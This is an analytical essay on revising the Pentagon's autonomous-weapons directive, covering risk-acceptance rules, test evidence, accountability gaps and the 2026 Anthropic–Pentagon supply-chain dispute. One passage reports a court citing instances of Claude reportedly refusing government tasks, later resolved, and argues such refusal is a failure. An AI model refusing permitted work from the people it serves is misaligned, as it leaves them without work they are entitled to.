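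### Definitions, speed or statute

People who want to revise the directive disagree about what is wrong with it, and some see its definitions as the main problem. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. The Pentagon could state, for instance, whether a "specific target group" still exists after its tanks have scattered. The services would then know sooner which weapons need the review, and would have less freedom to choose the convenient answer.

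CSIS analysts propose a larger change. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would classify any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a munition or on a distant server. The current directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so the proposal would extend testing to software in which one error could misdirect a hundred drones.

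However, the proposal is not entirely clear. The same analysts write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill." That could include a program that only recommends targets to an officer, even though the proposed definition leaves such a program out because a human still intervenes. The word "capable" could also bring in the munition that has an autonomous mode in its software but that the Army intends to use only under supervision. Reviewing that munition would be sensible, since changing one software setting might enable the autonomous mode, but reviewing every program that contributes to a strike could overwhelm three officials who have other jobs.

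Others mainly want approvals to move faster. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy must account for the capabilities adversaries bring to battle. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every attack by its autonomous drones, so a country that deliberates for years will fall behind. A clearer process can also be faster. In 2023, the Arms Control Association thought the new directive appeared intended to make autonomous weapons easier to advance by clarifying the review.

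Hegseth's counter-drone memo might offer a model for a faster senior review. ExecutiveGov reports that each approval hurdle for counter-drone work will have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. If a request for the loitering munition took 60 days and sat unread for 50 of them, a deadline could save most of that time without weakening the evidence. The deadline would be dangerous only if the munition were approved automatically when it passed, or if officials skipped the test report to meet it. Most of the time between the first and second reviews goes into building and testing the weapon, and shortening that part could mean fewer test flights over snowy farmyards.

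The third group wants Congress to write the requirements into law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in the summer of 2026 asking what the update would contain, and NOTUS reported about a week later that Gallego had received no reply. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate draft's provisions, said that existing law was not keeping up with AI. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 people have stayed in the loop whenever the military has used autonomous functions. The 2023 text does not require this, so if Congress wants people kept in the loop, the official's statement is a good argument for requiring it by statute.

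Horowitz takes a position between these groups. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons and because he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to pass a law keeping humans central to decisions about force. His trust is reasonable where the military and the public share an interest, such as avoiding guns that jam, but their interests align less well when the Army saves a month and others bear the risk.

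Rounds predicted that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months, which is the main difficulty with a statute. Congress had not passed even this year's defence bill by early December, so it could hardly revise test methods twice a year. But it could leave the methods, such as the number of winter flights, to the testers, and require by law an independent test, a maximum error rate set before the results are known, and a report of every waiver. The Pentagon could then change its methods whenever the technology changed, but it would need a vote in Congress to stop testing or reporting.

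## Who answers for the decision to field

Whatever a revised directive requires, somebody will still have to approve each weapon on incomplete evidence. A rule can make that person "accountable" in three different senses: it can name them as the decision-maker, give them the evidence to decide well, or attach consequences, such as dismissal or prosecution, to deciding badly. It can easily do one without the others. If a general signs for a munition after reading a one-page summary, it is clear who decided, but the general may never have learned that nobody flew the munition over snow.

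### What the directive gives each person

| Who | Named as responsible for | Evidence they get | Penalty in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three approving officials | Approving or refusing a weapon | Seven checks at each review, but no required test report | None |
| Deputy secretary | Waiving the review | None required | None |
| Military services | Designing, testing and submitting weapons | The most, since they run the tests | None |
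| Combatant commanders | Using weapons as tested and approved | Training and doctrine on the weapon's limits | None |
| Operators | Operating weapons with "appropriate care" | The same training, plus a clear display of the weapon's status | None |

The 2023 directive does much more to name the people responsible than to make sure they are informed. The Army can't refer a doubtful munition to the three officials and leave the judgment to them, because the Department of Defense lets each service support only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive. Everyone who authorises, directs or carries out an attack must also obey the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. Under one of the five AI ethical principles, the department's personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

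These people know very different amounts about the munition. The Army's testers may have watched it dive on two combine harvesters in 100 flights over civilian vehicles. The lieutenant who launches it learns about its limits from her training. If the training says only that the munition is "less reliable over farmland," she can't weigh the danger to a farmer as well as she could if she knew the test figure. The directive doesn't require anyone to give her that figure.

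Other rules provide some consequences. A court-martial can try a soldier for neglecting a duty or disobeying a regulation, though it may not enforce a regulation that only offers general guidelines. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is an officer and so can be court-martialed. The under secretaries are civilians. The president can dismiss them, and Congress can question them if it knows what they approved. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the White House memorandum of June 2026 creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce the civil-liberties duties it gives commanders.

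Human Rights Watch objected that the 2023 text replaced "shall," which indicates a legal obligation, with "will." A Pentagon official replied that the department had followed its style guide. The guide does forbid "shall," so the change probably means little.

The group's complaint about the definition of an unintended engagement has more substance. The 2012 text counted force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that nobody meant to target, and the 2023 text counts force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that indirect harm no longer counts. An example would be a fire that spreads to a clinic after the munition correctly hits a self-propelled gun. The official said that the department had meant to broaden the definition, which still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The clinic might therefore count under either text, but people who have to answer for unintended engagements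 ought to know whether it does.

### Signing for a hazard

The directive applies Military Standard 882E, which gives engineers a formal way to decide who must accept a risk. The Department of Defense (2012) issued the standard to govern system safety from design to disposal. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the subjects that this process must cover.

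A programme's engineers list each hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident, and try to remove it by redesign. If that fails, they add safety devices, warnings or training. They then rank the remaining danger, called the residual risk, by how severe the accident would be and how probable it is. The higher the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it in writing.

One hazard is that the Army's loitering munition mistakes a harvester for a gun and attacks it, which would probably kill the driver. According to a briefing on the standard from NDIA, a defence industry association, any hazard that could kill someone belongs in the worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic." The table shows how the rest of the ranking would then work, using the standard's example ranges for probability and treating one flight as the munition's whole life. The last column gives the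 number of flights without a wrong attack needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the top of each range.

| Chance of a fatal error per flight | Label | Risk level | Who accepts it | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Probable | High | The service's acquisition executive | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Occasional | High | The service's acquisition executive | 299 |
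| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious | The executive over a group of programmes | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium | The programme manager | About 3 million |

The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), an earlier version of the standard, gave the successive levels of sign-off as an example. Acquisition rules now set them.

Two errors with harvesters in 100 flights suggest a rate of about one in 50, which is "probable," so the risk is high. If the engineers retrain the classifier and the munition then completes 300 flights over farmland without the error, that is just enough to call the error "occasional," and the risk is still high. The Army would need about 3,000 such flights before a less senior official could sign. This is a sensible incentive, because the programme can get approval more easily by producing more evidence.

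A programme could also get a lower risk rating by choosing a more favourable measure of probability. A rate of one wrong attack per 2,000 flights sounds remote, but the Army should expect about two if it launches 4,000 munitions over farmland. The standard describes probability for a whole fleet as well as for a single item, so a careful official would ask for both. According to NDIA's briefing, a programme may also use its own definitions and matrix if the DoD component formally approves them.

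The directive follows much the same logic, since it too covers both probability and consequences and requires officials far above any programme to review some weapons. However, under the standard, the signatory depends on the risk engineers have assessed, while under the directive, the type of weapon determines whether it goes to the three officials, before anyone has tested it. A supervised depot gun that hits the wrong target once in 50 shots can therefore skip the senior review, while an unsupervised munition that errs once in 10,000 flights can't. The gun's risk would still need a high-level signature inside the Army, but the directive doesn't require the signed document to reach the three officials.

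### When nobody knows the probability

For a learned component, engineers often can't estimate the probability of a hazard. One of the standard's two answers, according to NDIA's briefing, is that engineers without data on rates should rely on descriptions in words. "Remote" means unlikely but possible, and "occasional" means likely to happen at some time in the item's life. Whether the service's top buyer or somebody lower must accept the risk of the harvester hazard may then depend on how a few people interpret those two definitions.

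LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability. Instead, they assess how severe the accident would be and how much control the software has. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), another briefing from the same year, confirms that this assessment is mandatory.

If the munition's classifier alone decides whether to dive, and nobody can intervene, the software falls in the category with the most control. That category and the possibility of a death together put it at the highest of five criticality levels. The programme must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it leaves out any of these tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing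 work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

This rule is good because it treats ignorance as a danger, but it suits neural networks poorly because engineers learn so little from reading the code. They could finish every task on the list and still not know how often the munition will attack a harvester. The completed list might reassure an official more than it should, and a senior official's approval doesn't make that probability any better known.

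### Does the directive mainly record who decided?

A sceptic might claim that the directive mainly settles who accepts the risk of an unpredictable weapon and does little to make the weapon more predictable. Some steps of this argument are stronger than others.

Named people must approve a weapon in the senior review, and even waiving that review requires the deputy secretary's approval. Exempt weapons go through the services' ordinary channels, where outsiders can seldom find out who approved them.

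The directive itself sets no error rate that automatically disqualifies a weapon. But every weapon also needs a legal review, and the law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. If a munition attacked tractors as readily as guns, the lawyers should reject it, whatever the officials thought of the risk. This legal standard is low, however, and a munition that picked the wrong vehicle twice in 100 flights would probably meet it, at least for use in an empty desert.

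Another premise is that tests can't reveal everything a learned component will do, so the officials always accept some behaviour that nobody has seen. The directive appears to rest on the same premise, since it requires monitoring after fielding.

The services have to test a weapon as well as get it approved, and engineers can fix much of what the tests uncover. The sceptic's conclusion that approval makes someone answerable for the risk but does little to reduce it therefore doesn't follow. If engineers cut the munition's mistaken attacks on farmers from 20 per 1,000 launches to one, they prevent 19 attacks, regardless of who signs the approval or whether that person reads the file. Whether the requirements mainly assign responsibility or reduce risk depends on how often test results lead to changes in a weapon and how often they are only filed. The department's records might show this,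 but it has published hardly anything from them.

One can also object that the sceptic is too generous, because the directive formalises approval but sets no consequences, which accountability in the full sense includes.

### The responsibility gap

*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, a court may find nobody to hold responsible. The machine can't form a criminal intention, and the programmer didn't intend the killing. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, but he may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do, and he can't punish a machine. Victims would have trouble suing, because US law largely protects the military and its contractors from claims over combat.

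Suppose the munition passes all 300 test flights and then kills the driver of a harvester. Everyone involved still acted reasonably. The lieutenant launched it where her orders allowed, her commander relied on the weapon's approval, the officials relied on a clean test record, and the engineers followed the department's manual.

The problem can arise even when a person chose the target. In the example of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones later broke the law of war while hunting the tanks one by one.

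A real case may already resemble this. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Someone may still be responsible, because somebody launched the drone toward a city and may have known what it was likely to hit.

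The same point answers part of Human Rights Watch's argument. If a commander knows that a weapon attacks farm vehicles and launches it over farms anyway, a court can judge that choice without considering the machine's intent. Test evidence makes such attacks foreseeable, so nobody who has seen the report of attacks on two harvesters in 100 flights can claim that a third was unforeseeable.

Some deaths would still have no culprit, as already happens with ordinary weapons when, for instance, a fin breaks on a guided bomb. In such cases the government can pay compensation and fix the fault, but Human Rights Watch can fairly reply that payment alone neither punishes nor deters. The disagreement is partly about how common such deaths would be, which nobody knows yet.

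### Blaming the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes what can look like the opposite problem. She argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over what it did. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

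The depot gun fires faster than a person can react, so the sergeant who supervises it could be blamed for a shot they had no time to stop. If the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter, an investigator could truthfully write that the sergeant failed to intervene. Yet the exemption for supervised defensive weapons depends on the sergeant's ability to intervene. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position.

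The 2023 directive gives the sergeant some protection. It lists "faulty human-machine interaction" separately from human error as a cause of failure, and it requires displays that make clear what the operator must do and what the weapon will do by itself. An investigator could therefore blame the design, but would need a record of how long trained crews took to react in trials. Without that record, it would be easier to conclude that the operator was too slow.

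Both arguments can be true of one accident. The law may find nobody guilty while the Army quietly ends the sergeant's career.

### What a named decision changes

In response to worries about an accountability gap, Horowitz insists that a human always authorises the use of force. If an autonomous aircraft attacks enemy bombers, the commander who sent it is accountable. He also thinks the senior review prompts leaders to take an extra look at unusual weapons and gives troops more confidence in using them.

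This settles who is responsible, but not whether that person knew enough. The commander who sends the aircraft isn't the person who accepted its test results, and probably never saw them.

Defenders of the review could go further than Horowitz and argue that programmes produce evidence they would otherwise skip when a senior official has to sign. An under secretary may ask whether a weapon was tested in snow because she would be embarrassed if a newspaper later reported that it wasn't. The Army, expecting the question, would fly it in winter before requesting approval. If so, the review improves the weapons it approves, and a count of refusals would miss most of its effect.

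The argument is plausible, but the public record can neither confirm nor refute it. There is also reason to expect the reverse. An official who has read the full report can't later claim that nobody knew about the harvesters, so a cautious one might prefer to approve the munition on a vague summary. Section 3 partly prevents this, since the Army has to run the tests whether or not anybody wants the results. Requiring the three officials to receive the full report, and to record that they did, would help more.

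### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, claimed a say in the decision. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then follow written instructions, summarise reports and describe pictures. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's court filing. That September the Pentagon asked for permission to put the model to "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

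Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor, ordering a policy that required them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement that day. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

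Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the Pentagon's practical objection, which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made on CNBC in November. He argued that the department's supply chain is full of weapons developers, so a model whose terms forbid weapons development is a risk to that chain. A stronger argument for the Pentagon's side is that voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a contractual ban blocks even uses that good tests would support.

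But "lawful" and "reliable" are different standards. A commander might lawfully use a munition that errs in 5% of its attacks if the area holds only enemy vehicles. A supplier that accepts any lawful use gives up its own check on reliability, leaving only the department's testing and reviews.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Hegseth made one formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and the other covers manipulation by "any person."

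The courts split along the same line. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its reasons (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

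The case isn't over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

Part of the majority's reasoning does concern reliability, but of a different kind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

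A model that refuses a valid order has arguably failed in the directive's sense too, since it hasn't performed as its users intended. So the Pentagon and Anthropic were each worried about an error that testers can count. Suppose testers show a model 500 scenes with enemy guns and 500 with only civilian vehicles. It declines to attack in 25 of the scenes with guns and approves an attack in 10 of the civilian scenes. The Pentagon would stress the 5% refusal rate and Anthropic the 2% rate of wrongly approved attacks, but both would be arguing about test results.

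The rulings may also affect how much suppliers tell the officials who approve weapons. Lin's decision currently protects a company that publicly criticises a military use of its model, while the appeals court lets the department exclude a company that builds a restriction on that use into the product. A supplier can still hand over poor test results without claiming a veto, and the reviewing officials need nothing more from it. But a company that saw Anthropic lose Pentagon business may hesitate to volunteer bad news. The June memorandum adds to the pressure. According to Small Wars Journal, agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies.

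### OpenAI's contract and the directive

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published part of the wording. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but rules out using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." It cites Directive 3000.09, by its 2023 date, as requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment.

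The directive requires human judgment rather than control, so it isn't clear that department policy "requires human control" of the loitering munition. If it doesn't, the clause's restriction doesn't apply to the munition.

The passage on testing is more useful because it requires testing before deployment, whereas Section 3 sets no deadline. The date may also matter, because OpenAI maintained that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. On that reading, its models would still have to meet the 2023 testing rules after the Pentagon revises the directive. A court might read the contract differently, and OpenAI would have to learn of a breach, perhaps in a classified programme, before it could object.

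OpenAI also agreed to run its models only in data centres, not on weapons, and argued that this technical limit ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The argument holds for a munition beyond radio contact, which can't reach a data centre. It is weaker for software on a distant server that assigns targets to a hundred drones while they stay connected. CSIS wants the directive to treat that kind of system as a weapon.

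### Who judged reliability

Anthropic judged its own models, which it knew better than anyone outside the company could, but its statement gave no error rates and described no trial in a weapon. The Pentagon mainly defended its right to decide, and published no tests showing that Claude or any other language model was fit to choose targets. It did trust Claude with other work, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. But a model's usefulness to staff at their desks is little evidence of how often it would confuse a harvester with a gun. The judges had to rule on supply-chain law and free speech, which did not require them to measure the model's accuracy.

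A company and a government department fought over reliability for most of a year, and neither published a relevant test. Such a test would be harder to design than one for the munition's classifier. A classifier labels pictures, while a language model may receive orders, reports and pictures, and small differences in wording can change its answer. If each of the munition's 360 combinations of vehicle, terrain, weather and light could be phrased in ten ways, there would be 3,600 cases to test. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt.

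If the Army proposed a munition controlled by a language model, and no exemption applied, the request would go to the three officials. Michael has one of the three votes on the test plan, and he has already argued in public that the department must be free to use such models for weapons. That doesn't disqualify him, since the directive gives the vote to whoever holds his post, and he could still demand strict tests. The department's manual on testing AI would be little help in choosing those tests, because it does not apply to generative AI.
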